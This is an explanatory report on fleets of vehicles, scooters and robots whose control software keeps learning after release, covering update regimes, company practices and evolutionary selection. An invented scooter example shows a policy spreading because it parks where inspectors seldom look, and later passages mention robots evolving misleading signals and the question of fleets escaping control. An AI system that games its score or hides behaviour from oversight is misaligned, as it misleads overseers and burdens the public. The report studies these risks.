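# Unintended behaviour in vehicle and scooter fleets that keep adapting after release

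## What does it mean for a vehicle to go on learning after release?

An adaptive fleet is a group of vehicles or robots that one operator runs on shared control software, which keeps changing while the machines are in service. Either the machines learn from what they encounter on the street, or computers at the operator's site learn from it and send the results back. In most vehicles, the software stays the same until the maker tests and sends a new version. Software that changes after its tests may start to behave in ways that nobody intended or checked. Because the machines share software, the same new behaviour can appear in many places at once.

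### Policies, parameters and training

A vehicle that drives without a person at the controls uses an automated driving system. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, defines this as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. Such a system is narrow AI, which means its makers built it for one kind of task and it has no general ability outside that task.

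Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, apply the term to machine learning for specific tasks within a well-defined context, and exclude systems that could adapt their own goals. They argue that such systems should not do safety-related work in open environments, even if engineers could build them, because nobody could be sure that the changing goals would remain appropriate. A vehicle that goes on learning can change how it drives without changing the goal people gave it.

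The policy is the part of the software that turns what the machine senses into what it does. Engineers write a learned policy as a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than as a set of rules. A training program then sets the parameters. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used two driving planners, one with about 2.0 million parameters and the other with about 6.0 million.

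Training proceeds by small corrections. The program feeds the model some examples, measures the error, works out which way each parameter would have to move to reduce that error, and moves it slightly:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × g

Here θ is a parameter, g is the slope of the error with respect to that parameter, and η is the step size. If the parameter is 0.80, the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new value is 0.78. A full retraining run in *ContinualDrive* made 32,420 rounds of these corrections. The same arithmetic works in a data centre and on a scooter's own processor, but the important difference for safety is whether anybody tests the new values before a machine uses them to move.

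Kinds of learning differ in what guides the improvement. In supervised learning, the examples come with correct answers. People outline every cyclist in thousands of street photographs, and the model adjusts until its outlines match theirs. In unsupervised learning, the data come without human-checked answers. A car driving in snow for the first time might adjust its camera software until snowy images produce the same overall pattern of signals as images from dry weather. Reinforcement learning uses a reward. A simulated car tries different ways through a junction, gains points for progress, loses points for collisions and hard braking, and shifts towards whatever earns the most points. Evolutionary learning needs only a ranking. Fifty simulated cars drive with different following distances, and a program copies the best scorers, with small changes, into the next fifty.

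The choice between them is already a matter for regulators. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, preferred narrow AI and supervised learning in its *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In a discussion of the paper, a representative of the carmakers asked why, and the FIA answered that this was a conservative position.

### Where a system works, and why its makers might let it change

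A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions for which its maker designed it. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) lists geography, time of day and road features among these conditions. Standardland's *ODD*, a glossary entry, gives the example of a vehicle that operates only inside a set area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. In its guidance, the University of York asks developers to show that a vehicle is safe within its domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Such evidence covers one particular set of parameters. When learning changes those parameters, the description of the domain may stay the same, but the tests supporting it were run on an earlier policy.

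The case for changing the parameters anyway rests on distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. *AdaptAV* (Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on an object detector small enough to run on a vehicle's computer. It used average precision, a score that rises with the objects a detector finds and falls with its false alarms. The detector scored 49% for cars on images from the collection that supplied its training data, but 0.6% on a second collection of street images. Some of that drop may come from differences in image format and labelling rather than in the streets themselves. Retraining on the new images raised the score to nearly 60%, so an operator has reason to retrain when its vehicles move to a new city or into winter.

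### An invented fleet of 1,000 scooters

A made-up case helps to keep the possibilities apart. A hire company runs 1,000 electric scooters in one city. When a customer gets off, the scooter rides itself slowly to a parking place and waits there for the next hire. Its policy contains a few adjustable numbers. One sets how far from the nearest busy doorway it parks, and another sets how fast it passes pedestrians on the way. Every night the company gives each scooter a score:

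score = the day's hire income − the day's collection costs

Collection costs are what the company pays staff to fetch scooters that have run flat, fallen over or stopped in the wrong place. A scooter that brought in 20 euros and cost 5 euros to collect scores 15.

The fleet and its numbers are invented, so nothing that happens in it is evidence about real scooters. The example is useful because its score, income minus costs, is so ordinary. That score is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for what people want. People in this city also want clear pavements and to walk along them without having to jump aside, but the score reflects those wishes only if they affect hires or collections.

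### Five degrees of change

The terms for change after release are still unsettled. UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of terms for a working group at the United Nations body that writes international vehicle rules, is updated as needed and was last revised in May 2026. To judge what could go wrong, it helps to sort the possibilities by what changes, how fast, and who checks the change before it takes effect on the street. The speeds below are rough orders of magnitude.

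| Degree | What changes | How fast | Who checks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with recalibration | Sensor corrections, within preset limits | During or between trips | The maker, once, before release |
| Offline retraining and over-the-air update | The fleet's parameters, in one step | Weeks or months | The maker's testers and, for some functions, an approval authority |
| Continual central updates | The fleet's parameters, in many small steps | Minutes to days | Automatic tests at most |
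| Online learning | The parameters of a single vehicle | Seconds to hours | Nobody |
| Evolutionary adaptation | The mix of variants across the fleet | One round of scoring, perhaps a day | Nobody checks each variant; people may have written the scoring rule |

A frozen model is a learned model whose parameters do not change while it is in use. A vehicle with a frozen model still makes small adjustments. If a pothole tilts a camera by a degree, a recalibration routine can compare where fixed features appear in the image with where they should appear, and correct for the tilt. On the hypothetical scooters, a similar routine might correct distance measurements for tyre wear. The preferred parking distance and the passing speed would stay as the company set them.

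In offline retraining, the learning happens at the maker's site. Vehicles send back recordings, engineers train a new version of the model on them, and testers compare it with the old one. The company then sends the new version to vehicles already in use as an over-the-air software update. Between updates, every vehicle runs a frozen model. Li and colleagues base the decision to release on whether the new version performs better than the one in service, and on which situations it fails in that the old version handled.

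Their experiment suggests that the second question matters. They treated two planners as the versions in service, retrained them on recorded expert driving in seven groups of traffic situations, one group after another, and tested the old and new versions in simulation. In one run, a planner that had passed 32 of 56 test situations failed 19 of those 32 after retraining and passed only 4 that it had previously failed. None of the 24 main runs, which covered four retraining methods, measurably improved on the version in service. Training on all seven groups together recovered much of the loss but did not raise the score above the original's.

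A simpler test could have missed the damage. When the team only compared planned paths with recorded ones, 6 of the 12 retrained versions of the smaller planner scored better than the original, but all 12 scored worse than the original when their own decisions moved the simulated car. The team took its stream of "new" data from an existing archive and had trained the smaller planner itself, so the results don't show how often a carmaker's update makes a car worse. They are still a good reason to have retrained versions tested before they go on the road.

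An update carries any fault it contains to every vehicle. The ITF report warns that unexpected behaviour after an update may lead to a cluster of crashes with a common cause, which forecasts that assume random, independent failures would be unlikely to predict. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) therefore recommends that updates not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes.

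Continual central updates keep the learner at the operator's site but shorten the interval so far that human review has little room. Zhu and colleagues built a prototype of such a loop:

1. A small autonomous shuttle compresses its camera images into video and uploads them to a cloud computer.
2. A large detection model marks the objects in the images. The shuttle could not use this model itself, since it needs about 130 milliseconds per image on the shuttle's processor, against about 5 for the small detector on board.
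3. A training program treats those marks as correct answers and retrains the small detector.
4. The cloud computer sends the retrained detector back, and the shuttle starts to use it.

Ten passes through one batch of images took 178 seconds. Zhu and colleagues don't describe anyone reviewing the new detector before the shuttle relies on it. No one checks the large model's marks either, so this is unsupervised adaptation in the broad sense of learning from incoming data without human-checked answers. In the team's own test, the large model's average precision for detecting people was 45%. The prototype ran on one shuttle, and the team left a version with many vehicles to future work. The equivalent in the scooter fleet would be a central computer that sends all 1,000 scooters a new parking distance every hour, based on the last hour's hires.

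In online learning, the vehicle changes its own parameters during operation, with no separate release step, so the correction formula runs on the same machine that is moving among pedestrians. Vehicles that started out identical then develop different policies. A scooter used on a wide boulevard may settle on a higher passing speed than one used in a crowded market. After a month the company could have 1,000 different policies, and it would learn little about the rest by testing any one of them. A runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the vehicle's behaviour during operation and can overrule or stop it, may catch a bad action as it happens, but it does not examine the new policy before the vehicle uses it.

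Regulators raised the difference between learning in one vehicle and learning across a fleet early on. In 2021, a speaker at a United Nations working party named continuous learning in individual vehicles as an issue still to address, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Two years later, the working party discussed *Initial points and terms to support discussions around the use of AI* (2023), a paper from CLEPA and OICA, the associations of parts suppliers and carmakers. The French expert welcomed the principle that makers validate software and then freeze it. The expert from the International Telecommunication Union advised the group to consider a general ban on online learning in automotive products.

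Evolutionary adaptation can do without the correction formula altogether. Each machine runs a slightly different variant of the policy, and the variants that score best replace the others, with small random changes on the way:

θ(child) = θ(parent) + a small random amount

No program has to work out which changes would be an improvement, because variants are selected by their scores. In the scooter fleet, the company's server could rank all 1,000 variants each night and load altered copies of the highest-scoring ones onto the lowest-scoring scooters. An engineer might check the average score every morning without ever looking at an individual parking distance.

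A fleet can go on learning without a central server. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2017) reviews two decades of research on robots that evolve among themselves while they work, with no central authority choosing which variants survive. Each robot senses and acts as usual and, if its designers have set an objective, records its own performance. When two robots come within range of each other, they exchange the numbers that define their controllers, and each stores what it receives. Once a robot's allotted time or virtual energy runs out, it selects one or more stored controllers, combines or alters them, and starts running the result.

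The early work used groups of fewer than ten robots, which are very different from a commercial fleet on public streets. Bredeche and colleagues explain in their review that selection continues even when designers set no objective, because some controllers still spread to other robots more readily than others. If scooters exchanged parameters whenever they parked within radio range, a variant that parked where other scooters gathered would have more chances to spread, whether or not any customer wanted a scooter there.

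## How much do today's vehicles, scooters and robots learn in service?

Waymo and Tesla both train new driving software on recordings from their fleets and send the finished version to the cars as a release. In the five degrees of change set out above, this is offline retraining. Some robots with arms have gone further and received updates while working. In an experiment that the robot maker AgiBot published in January 2026, a central computer sent new parameters to ten robots, and each began using them once it had finished its current attempt.

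### How driving software changes

Waymo runs a taxi service whose cars have no human driver. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two ways in which the company improves their software. One is reinforcement learning in simulation. The other starts from real driving:

1. A model that Waymo calls the Critic goes through recordings of the fleet and flags poor driving.
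2. Waymo generates better alternatives to the flagged behaviour and uses them as training data.
3. A training program retrains the driving model.
4. The new version drives in a simulator, and the Critic checks whether the fault has gone.
5. Waymo's safety process looks for unreasonable risk. Only if it finds none does the new version go to the cars.

Waymo's fleet supplies millions of miles of driving a week, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Software sorts and labels the recordings before retraining, and feedback from riders and local communities helps identify problems. Waymo says this automation frees its engineers for the most complex cases, which implies that people don't check every label. Parts of the process therefore come close to unsupervised adaptation. The shuttle built by Zhu and colleagues also learned from labels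 produced by a larger model, but Waymo involves people in the decision about release.

That decision matters a lot because the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one underlying model. Waymo warns that without a robust Critic the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". If the underlying model handled some situations badly, such as encounters with an unusual kind of road vehicle, the Critic might have the same weakness and pass a version that it should have failed.

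According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies twelve acceptance criteria before it releases a safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or introduces a new type of vehicle. An internal steering committee and an internal safety board have roles in the decision. Waymo adds that the industry has not agreed on how a company should show that its vehicles are ready. The company's posts do not give the usual interval between releases or the number of versions the review has rejected, so an outsider cannot tell how strict the review is.

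Waymo does not state outright that the parameters in its cars stay fixed between releases, but its review process would make little sense otherwise, because a car that altered its own policy would be running unreviewed software. The cars also run smaller "student" models, which Waymo trains to reproduce the output of much larger ones. The large models do not fit on a vehicle's computer, so this training has to happen elsewhere.

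Tesla trained the neural network in Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in a data centre, though its public language once suggested something closer to learning on the road. In 2015 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said of the fleet that "when one car learns something, they all learn it", as Fortune (2015) reported. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence that the company prepared for European approval, covers the system, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road and remains responsible. Its neural network, a learned model of the kind described above, imitates good human driving from recorded examples. In 2023 Tesla had 14,000 graphics processors in the data centre and could draw on 30 petabytes of video, according to AIwire (2023).

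Improvements then reach the cars through over-the-air updates, according to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual. The driving parameters probably stay fixed between updates, though this is inferred from the arrangement.

Tesla describes collision avoidance, safe distances and attention to traffic signals as "natural emergent properties" of the network's learning. In other words, the network learned these behaviours from training examples, and engineers did not write a separate rule for each. A retrained version may therefore differ from the old one in ways that nobody intended. When Li and colleagues retrained planners, the planners failed situations they had previously passed.

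The checks on a new Tesla version depend on the country. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, explains that makers in the United States certify their own vehicles and the authority checks them afterwards, while in the European Union an authority must approve them in advance. RDW approved Tesla's system for Dutch roads in April 2026. The test programme covered more than 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads and over 4,500 scenarios on test tracks, according to Electrek (2026).

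The approval also requires Tesla to check any significant software update with RDW in advance, according to The Star's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026). *ADAS L2 developments*, by RDW officials Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), lists an assessment of how software updates affect the exemptions that Tesla's approval rests on. RDW has since assessed and approved a set of changes to the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving.

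RDW also monitors the system on the road. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that RDW has, for the time being, raised the required reporting from yearly to monthly. By then, nearly 40,000 cars with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any incidents that RDW considered relevant. European and American Teslas run different software versions, so even Tesla's fleet, which Musk described as a single network, does not share one policy.

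Competition gives companies a reason to shorten the time between releases. In *The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on applying DevOps to automated driving. DevOps, a software industry practice, ties development closely to operation so that a company can monitor its product and release improvements quickly. Automotive safety standards, however, require careful analysis and testing around each change. Nouri and colleagues sorted the resulting difficulties into 11 groups and found that several still lack a solution. They consider speed and safety compatible, provided that a company treats safety as a precondition and moves only as fast as that allows.

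Outsiders depend heavily on what companies choose to publish about how much their machines learn in service. The US road safety agency encourages developers of automated vehicles to publish a safety self-assessment but does not require one. Nouri and colleagues counted 28 companies with a link to such a report or to a safety page.

### What changes on the vehicle between releases

A car can behave differently from one week to the next even though its policy has the same parameters, because the policy's output also depends on what goes into it:

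action = policy(sensor readings, map, settings; θ)

Learning, in the sense of this report, changes θ, which stands for all the parameters together. Other adjustments leave θ unchanged. Calibration corrects the sensor readings, a map update changes the map, a driver who asks for a longer following distance changes a setting, and a car that remembers the way to a parking space has stored a route.

Calibration is the clearest example of a change that a car makes by itself. Tesla's *Model 3 Owner's Manual* describes a calibration process that runs while somebody drives the car. The features that depend on it become available only after it is complete and the driver has stopped and shifted into Park. According to the manual, owners should contact Tesla if calibration has not finished after 100 miles. The process has a fixed purpose and an expected end, unlike a policy that keeps adjusting itself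 to whatever earns a high score.

Map changes can have wider effects. Waymo says an automated system continuously updates its detailed maps, but does not describe a release review for each change. If a wrong entry marked an open lane as closed, many cars might avoid that lane on the same day. Waymo's cars compare the map with data from their cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), which should limit the damage.

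If the hire company sends the hypothetical scooters a list of streets where parking is forbidden, they will park elsewhere without having learned anything, and an employee can read the list and correct it. If the scooters instead learn from hire income how far from doorways to park, the company has to work out from their behaviour what has changed.

### A scooter with a person at the controls

A real company, Tortoise, tried to solve the invented scooters' problem of what to do with a scooter after its rider leaves. KnowTechie's *Self-driving technology is not ready for our stupid, unpredictable streets* describes Tortoise's 2019 demonstration. The company fitted an existing scooter with a Raspberry Pi computer, a camera and a microcontroller so that a person elsewhere could steer it to a parking place. It planned to charge a fixed monthly price, and promised lower operating costs and less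 clutter on the streets. Someone would still have had to go out and pick up any scooter that had fallen over.

The invented company subtracts these collection costs from each scooter's income. Tortoise meant to reduce them with remote drivers, and KnowTechie mentions no learning from the trips. Recordings of a remote driver's work could in principle train a driving policy later, but that would be a separate product. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from an opinion column, hostile to self-driving scooters, about a single demonstration several years ago. The column gives no reason to think that a fleet of self-parking scooters operates today.

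### Robots that retrain in rounds

The evidence of learning in service is better for robots that handle objects, because two companies have published their methods in detail. Both use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. Such a model can do a wider range of tasks than the driving systems covered here, but the way it learns from a fleet does not depend on that range.

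At the company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, trained two-armed robots to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. Their method works in rounds:

1. The robots attempt a task many times. People record whether each attempt succeeded. During some attempts an expert watches, and takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. A training program uses these records to train a second model, which estimates from the camera images how many steps remain until the task is complete.
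3. The program marks each of the robot's actions as positive or negative, depending on how far it advanced the task. The expert's corrections always count as positive.
4. The policy trains on good and bad attempts alike, with the marks as an extra input. When the robot goes back to work, the software sets that input to "positive".

The mark depends on a quantity called the advantage. For a successful attempt, and leaving out the scaling that the team applies, it comes to:

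advantage = (estimated steps left before − estimated steps left after) − steps taken

Suppose the model estimates that a robot needs 100 more steps to fold a shirt. Ten steps later, it estimates 80. The robot has made 20 steps' worth of progress in 10 steps, so the advantage is 20 − 10 = 10. If the shirt had slipped and the estimate had stayed at 100, the advantage would have been 0 − 10 = −10. The team sets a threshold for each task, and actions with an advantage above it count as positive. This lets the policy learn from an attempt that mixes good and bad movements.

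Four robots practised folding T-shirts and shorts, making 300 attempts in each of two rounds with no expert corrections. By the end they folded about 50% more items per hour. On the harder tasks of making espresso and folding many kinds of clothing, training on the robots' own experience more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The team also used the method to correct one fault, in which the policy often left a shirt's collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

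Progress was not always steady. For box assembly, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with expert corrections. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round and reached about twice its starting level only after the second. A fleet that installed each new version automatically would have assembled boxes more slowly until the second update. In a car, a similar temporary loss of skill could injure somebody.

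Amin and colleagues also start each round from the original pre-trained model and train it on all the data collected so far, instead of building on the previous round's version. They found this useful for avoiding drift over several rounds. They say the system isn't fully autonomous, because people judge the attempts, correct mistakes and put the scene back in order. The method is offline retraining, since the team collects a batch of data, retrains the model and then deploys the result, but it needs hundreds of attempts instead of months of driving.

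### Robots that receive updates while they work

*SOP* (2026), the paper on AgiBot's experiment, describes a system that removes the wait between rounds. Each robot uploads a recording to the central computer whenever an attempt ends. If the robot is about to fail, a person can take over, and the computer receives the recording of the rescue as well. The computer keeps training on the incoming data and publishes new parameters every 25 training steps, which typically reach the robots within seconds or tens of seconds. Each robot switches to them between attempts, so its policy does not change halfway through folding a shirt.

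The central computer doesn't train on the new recordings alone. It mixes them with older human demonstrations, gives every task equal weight, and adjusts the mixture according to the policy's recent errors on each kind of data:

share of new data = exp(α × error on new data) / [exp(α × error on new data) + exp(error on old data)]

The factor α is greater than 1, which favours new data. If, for illustration, α were 1.5 and the errors were 0.6 on new data and 0.4 on old data, the share of new data would be about 62%. The system keeps this share between 20% and 80%, so at least a fifth of the training examples for each task come from the older demonstrations. This should help to preserve what the policy already knew, but it is a looser safeguard than starting each round from the original model, because every update builds on the one before.

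In the main experiment, four robots restocked shelves, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes, all using one shared policy. After three hours of this training, with people correcting mistakes, the policy succeeded in 94% to 98% of attempts across the three kinds of task. The laundry and box results come from 50 trials each, and 48 successes in 50 would be consistent with a true rate of about 86% to 99%. On the shelves, about 70% of the test objects had typically also appeared during training, so the result is weaker evidence of how the policy handles unfamiliar goods.

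A further test on shelf restocking compared fleets of different sizes:

| Robots | Success rate after 3 hours | Time to reach 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 174 minutes |
| 2 | 88.7% | 127 minutes |
| 4 | 92.5% | 72 minutes |

The four robots reached the target 2.4 times as fast as the single one, which gives an operator a reason to connect its machines. Experience from the robots' own mistakes also helped more than further demonstrations. When the AgiBot team added 80 hours of human demonstrations to a model trained on half of the available data, its success rate rose from 57.6% to 61.2%. Three hours with the new system raised the rate from 57.1% to 80.0%. Extra demonstrations show successful attempts, but they may never include the particular way a robot's current policy fails.

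*SOP* calls this online training in its title, because the robots work while the system learns. On the scale used here it is continual central updating, because the central computer does the learning. The paper describes no test or approval after the computer publishes new parameters and before a robot uses them. In practice the check comes later, when a person sees a robot about to fail and takes over. The AgiBot team leaves open whether the gains continue in much larger fleets, and how the system could keep learning new skills without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills through new training.

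The technical parts of this system could carry over to vehicles more easily than the conditions it works under. A hypothetical scooter finishes a parking trip much as a robot finishes folding a shirt, so it could switch to a new policy while standing still. Sending the policy would also be easy, because it consists of a few numbers, whereas AgiBot's robots received about 780 megabytes per update. But a scooter that hits a pedestrian cannot try again the way a robot can after somebody has tidied up a dropped shirt. The company would also need enough people to watch 1,000 scooters and take over in time, and its nightly score of income minus costs could not replace them.

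### What is available now

No published account of the systems below describes a machine changing its own driving or movement policy, or high-scoring variants being copied from one machine to another. "Not stated" in the table means that the company's account does not settle the point.

| System | Degree of change | Who approves a change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's driverless taxis | Offline retraining; fixed parameters between releases are inferred, not stated | Waymo's own safety process, for safety-relevant updates | Waymo; Waymo |
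| Waymo's maps | Continuous updates to the map, with no change to the policy's parameters | Not stated for individual map changes | Waymo |
| Tesla's driver assistance, Netherlands | Offline retraining with over-the-air updates; fixed parameters between updates are inferred | Tesla, with RDW checking significant updates in advance | Tesla; The Star |
| Tesla's driver assistance, United States | As in the Netherlands, with different software versions | Tesla; the authority checks afterwards | RDW |
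| Tesla's calibration | Recalibration of a frozen model | Nobody each time; the features stay off until it is complete | Tesla |
| Tortoise's scooter, 2019 demonstration | No learning described; a person steers remotely | Does not apply | KnowTechie |
| Physical Intelligence's robots | Offline retraining, in rounds of several hundred attempts | The research team, between rounds | Amin and colleagues |
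| AgiBot's ten robots | Continual central updates, every 25 training steps | No approval step described; people correct failures as they occur | *SOP* |

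## How can selection across a fleet produce behaviour nobody chose?

Waymo, Tesla, Physical Intelligence and AgiBot improve their policies by retraining them. An operator could also copy the policy of whichever machine scores best, which would take little new technology. Evolution needs variation, copies that resemble their originals, and a reason why some variants leave more copies than others. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) argues that evolution can happen wherever these conditions hold, in computers as well as in living things.

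The hypothetical scooter fleet would meet the conditions as soon as its server started copying policies between scooters. The policies already vary, a scooter that receives another's policy file parks much as the other did, and the nightly score determines which scooter's file the server copies.

Researchers call the formula behind such a score a fitness function, and Lehman and colleagues compare its use to horse breeding. A breeder who wants fast horses will still notice one that bites, but a fitness function measures only the traits written into it. A program that copies high scorers also copies all their other traits.

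### The Price equation

The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, gives the change in the average of any measurable trait from one round of copying to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, such as the speed at which a scooter passes pedestrians. Fitness, w, is the number of scooters that run a given scooter's policy in the next round. A bar and E both mean an average over the fleet. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when scooters with a high z tend to have a high w. In the second term, the transmission term, Δz is the difference in z between a copy and its original.

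For example, a fleet might have four scooters that pass pedestrians at 5, 5, 7 and 7 km/h, an average of 6. Overnight, the server replaces one of the slow policies with a copy of a fast one, so the four original policies have fitness values of 1, 0, 1 and 2. The covariance between fitness and speed is the average of their product (6.5) minus the product of their averages (6). Average fitness is 1, so the equation gives a rise of 0.5 km/h, which matches the new fleet's average of 6.5 km/h (5, 7, 7 and 7). If the server also lowered every policy's passing speed by 0.2 km/h as it wrote the new files, the transmission term would be −0.2 and the average would rise by only 0.3 km/h.

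The formula doesn't depend on what the company wanted, or even on whether the trait helped to produce the copies. If the fast scooters scored well only because they happened to stand near the railway station that day, their passing speed still spreads that night, because it correlates with fitness. The equation correctly describes any single round, but it can't predict the next one unless the correlation lasts. The correlation will last if the habit improves the score every day, but probably not if it came from a lucky position near the station.

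### A parking habit that spreads

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an ordinary scooter scores 15 euros a day, which is 20 from hires minus 5 for collection. A random change makes a few scooters more likely to stop in recesses and back alleys, where collection staff seldom look. These scooters lose a few hires and bring in 19.25 euros, but their collection costs only 3.50 because staff find them less often. Their score is 15.75, 5% higher than an ordinary scooter's. The fleet and all the figures are invented.

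If the server hands out copies in proportion to score, each round multiplies the odds (the number of alley-parking scooters divided by the number of others) by 1.05:

odds after t rounds = odds at the start × 1.05^t

If 10 scooters out of 1,000 start with a habit, the odds that a given scooter has it are 1 to 99. If selection multiplies those odds by 1.05 each round, the habit reaches half the fleet, where the odds are 1, after ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 rounds. That takes a little under two years with weekly rounds, or about three months with daily rounds.

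| Round | Scooters with the habit, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 30 | 42 |
| 60 | 159 |
| 94 | 498 |
| 120 | 779 |
| 150 | 938 |

After 30 daily rounds, the habit has raised the fleet's average score by only about 0.2%, which is easy to miss. An engineer who noticed the increase would think it was good news. Meanwhile, residents find scooters in their alleys, though nobody at the company decided to put them there.

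Other features can spread along with the habit. For example, the first ten alley-parking scooters might also have passed pedestrians at 8 km/h, while the rest of the fleet passed them at 6 km/h. Because the server copies the whole file, the average passing speed would then rise from 6.02 to about 7 km/h by round 94, even if speed had no effect on the score. This assumes that the small random alterations cancel out on average.

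People can also use the transmission term to stop the spread. If staff found and reset more than 1 in 21 of the alley-parking scooters each round, the resets would outweigh the 5% advantage and the habit would decline. That's a low rate of inspection, but the inspectors have to know what to look for, and these scooters park where staff seldom go.

Real scores would be less orderly, and chance can remove a good variant early. If the number of copies varies randomly around its average (following a Poisson distribution), a single scooter with a 5% advantage has only about a 9% chance of founding a lasting line. With ten such scooters, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. As a rough rule, selection outweighs chance when the fleet size multiplied by the advantage is well above 1. For a 5% advantage, this product is 50 in a fleet of 1,000 scooters but 0.4 in a laboratory group of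 eight robots, where chance would mostly outweigh such small advantages.

Selection can favour a variant even when scores are noisy. Suppose the standard deviation of daily scores is half the average, and the server replaces the lowest-scoring fifth of the fleet with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. The alley-parking variant would still leave about 5.6% more copies than the others while it is rare.

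The weakest assumption is that the advantage stays at 5% for 94 rounds. Once several hundred scooters are parked in alleys, collectors will probably start looking there. The collection costs would then return and the habit might stop spreading, but it would already be a nuisance.

### Automatic promotion after A/B tests

A company can run this process without calling it evolution. In an A/B test, it gives some users version A of its software and others version B, then compares the two on a chosen measure, as website operators routinely do. With automatic promotion, a program installs the better-scoring version for everyone once the difference is large enough, and engineers build the next version from it. Their edits provide variation, each new version inherits code from the last one kept, and the measure determines which version is kept.

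Suppose an engineer at the scooter company writes version B, which takes a shorter route to the parking place. As a side effect, more scooters end up in alleys, and the average score rises from 15 euros to 15.75. The company runs B on 500 scooters and A on the other 500 for two weeks. If daily scores again have a standard deviation of half the average and each day counts as independent, the standard error of the comparison is about 0.13 euros. The difference of 0.75 euros is nearly six times that, so the program promotes B. Automatic promotion brings the habit to every scooter on day 15, whereas copying in proportion to score needed 94 rounds to bring it to half the fleet.

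An engineer wrote version B, and colleagues may have reviewed the code, but they would have seen only a change that shortened the route. When a tuning program generates the candidates by varying the parameters, nobody reviews even that much. Waymo's safety process and RDW's advance check on Tesla's significant updates would both interrupt such a loop, because a new version needs more than a better score to be released.

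### Robots that passed on their own controllers

In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) first demonstrated that evolution can run among machines while they work. Their eight small robots exchanged parts of their control programs without a central computer, and nobody scored them, chose the parents or repositioned them for a new trial. An electrified floor supplied power. Each robot had two wheels and two light sensors and had to reach a light. The evolving numbers in its control program set how strongly each sensor drove each wheel. The evolved controllers outperformed one the team had designed by hand.

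The robots moved in ways their builders did not expect. Some reversed towards the light, and others spun as they gradually curved closer to it. According to Lehman and colleagues, far more combinations of the evolving numbers produce spinning than produce the smooth approach in textbooks, so random changes are more likely to lead to it. Spinning also worked at higher speeds, coped better with small differences between robots and left fewer of them stuck in corners. It was a better solution to the task as the team had set it, although it would frighten people on a pavement.

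Critics of evolutionary robotics had objected that real trials take too long. Watson and colleagues respond to a calculation by two of these critics, Mataric and Cliff, in which each controller gets a 15-second trial for every combination of five settings with four values each. With 100 controllers per generation, a single robot would take roughly five years to finish the hundredth generation. A hundred robots working in parallel would take 18 days.

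The objection was serious for laboratories, which have to buy the extra robots and keep them running. A hire company already has its machines on the street, and its customers pay for the trials. Ninety-four daily rounds on 1,000 scooters amount to 94,000 scooter-days, which would take a single scooter about 257 years.

In *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues tested mEDEA, a form of embodied evolution with no task score. Each robot passes its controller, called a genome, to others nearby. At the end of a fixed period, it deletes its own genome, randomly picks one of those it has received and alters it slightly. A robot that has received none stands still and waits.

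The random choice ignores quality, but it still favours genomes that reach many robots. If four robots have received a genome and each picks at random from five, that genome will be copied 4 × 1/5 = 0.8 times on average. If eight such robots have received it, the average is 1.6. This advantage depends on a limited radio range. If every robot heard every other, all genomes would have the same chance of being copied, and any difference in how far they spread would be due to luck.

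The main experiment used 100 simulated robots for 150 generations. For the first 75 generations, the robots only had to meet one another. The team then added an energy requirement without changing the method. Each robot used one unit of energy per step, could store 400, and gained 100 from each food item it reached. A robot that ran out stopped, and its genome was lost. The population now had to balance meeting others against finding food, and the team reports that it adapted. The team also ran the method on 20 real robots.

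An operator gains this adaptability but loses control over the goal, because mEDEA has no fitness function to edit. If the hypothetical scooters exchanged policies this way, the company could still measure income, but income would affect which policies spread only where it happened to correlate with meeting other scooters.

Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk argue in *Embodied artificial evolution* (2012) that evolution in the physical world is harder to steer than evolution inside a computer, where the experimenter controls every part. They call a system weakly embodied if only its software evolves and people still build the bodies. A scooter fleet would fit this description. As long as all copying of the software goes through the company's server, the company can stop it by switching off one program. This is relevant to the dispute over whether an evolving fleet could escape human control.

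### What happens when each machine is scored alone

Machines that compete for the same thing can raise their own scores in ways that lower the others' scores. In experiments at two Swiss universities, robots evolved signals that misled nearby robots.

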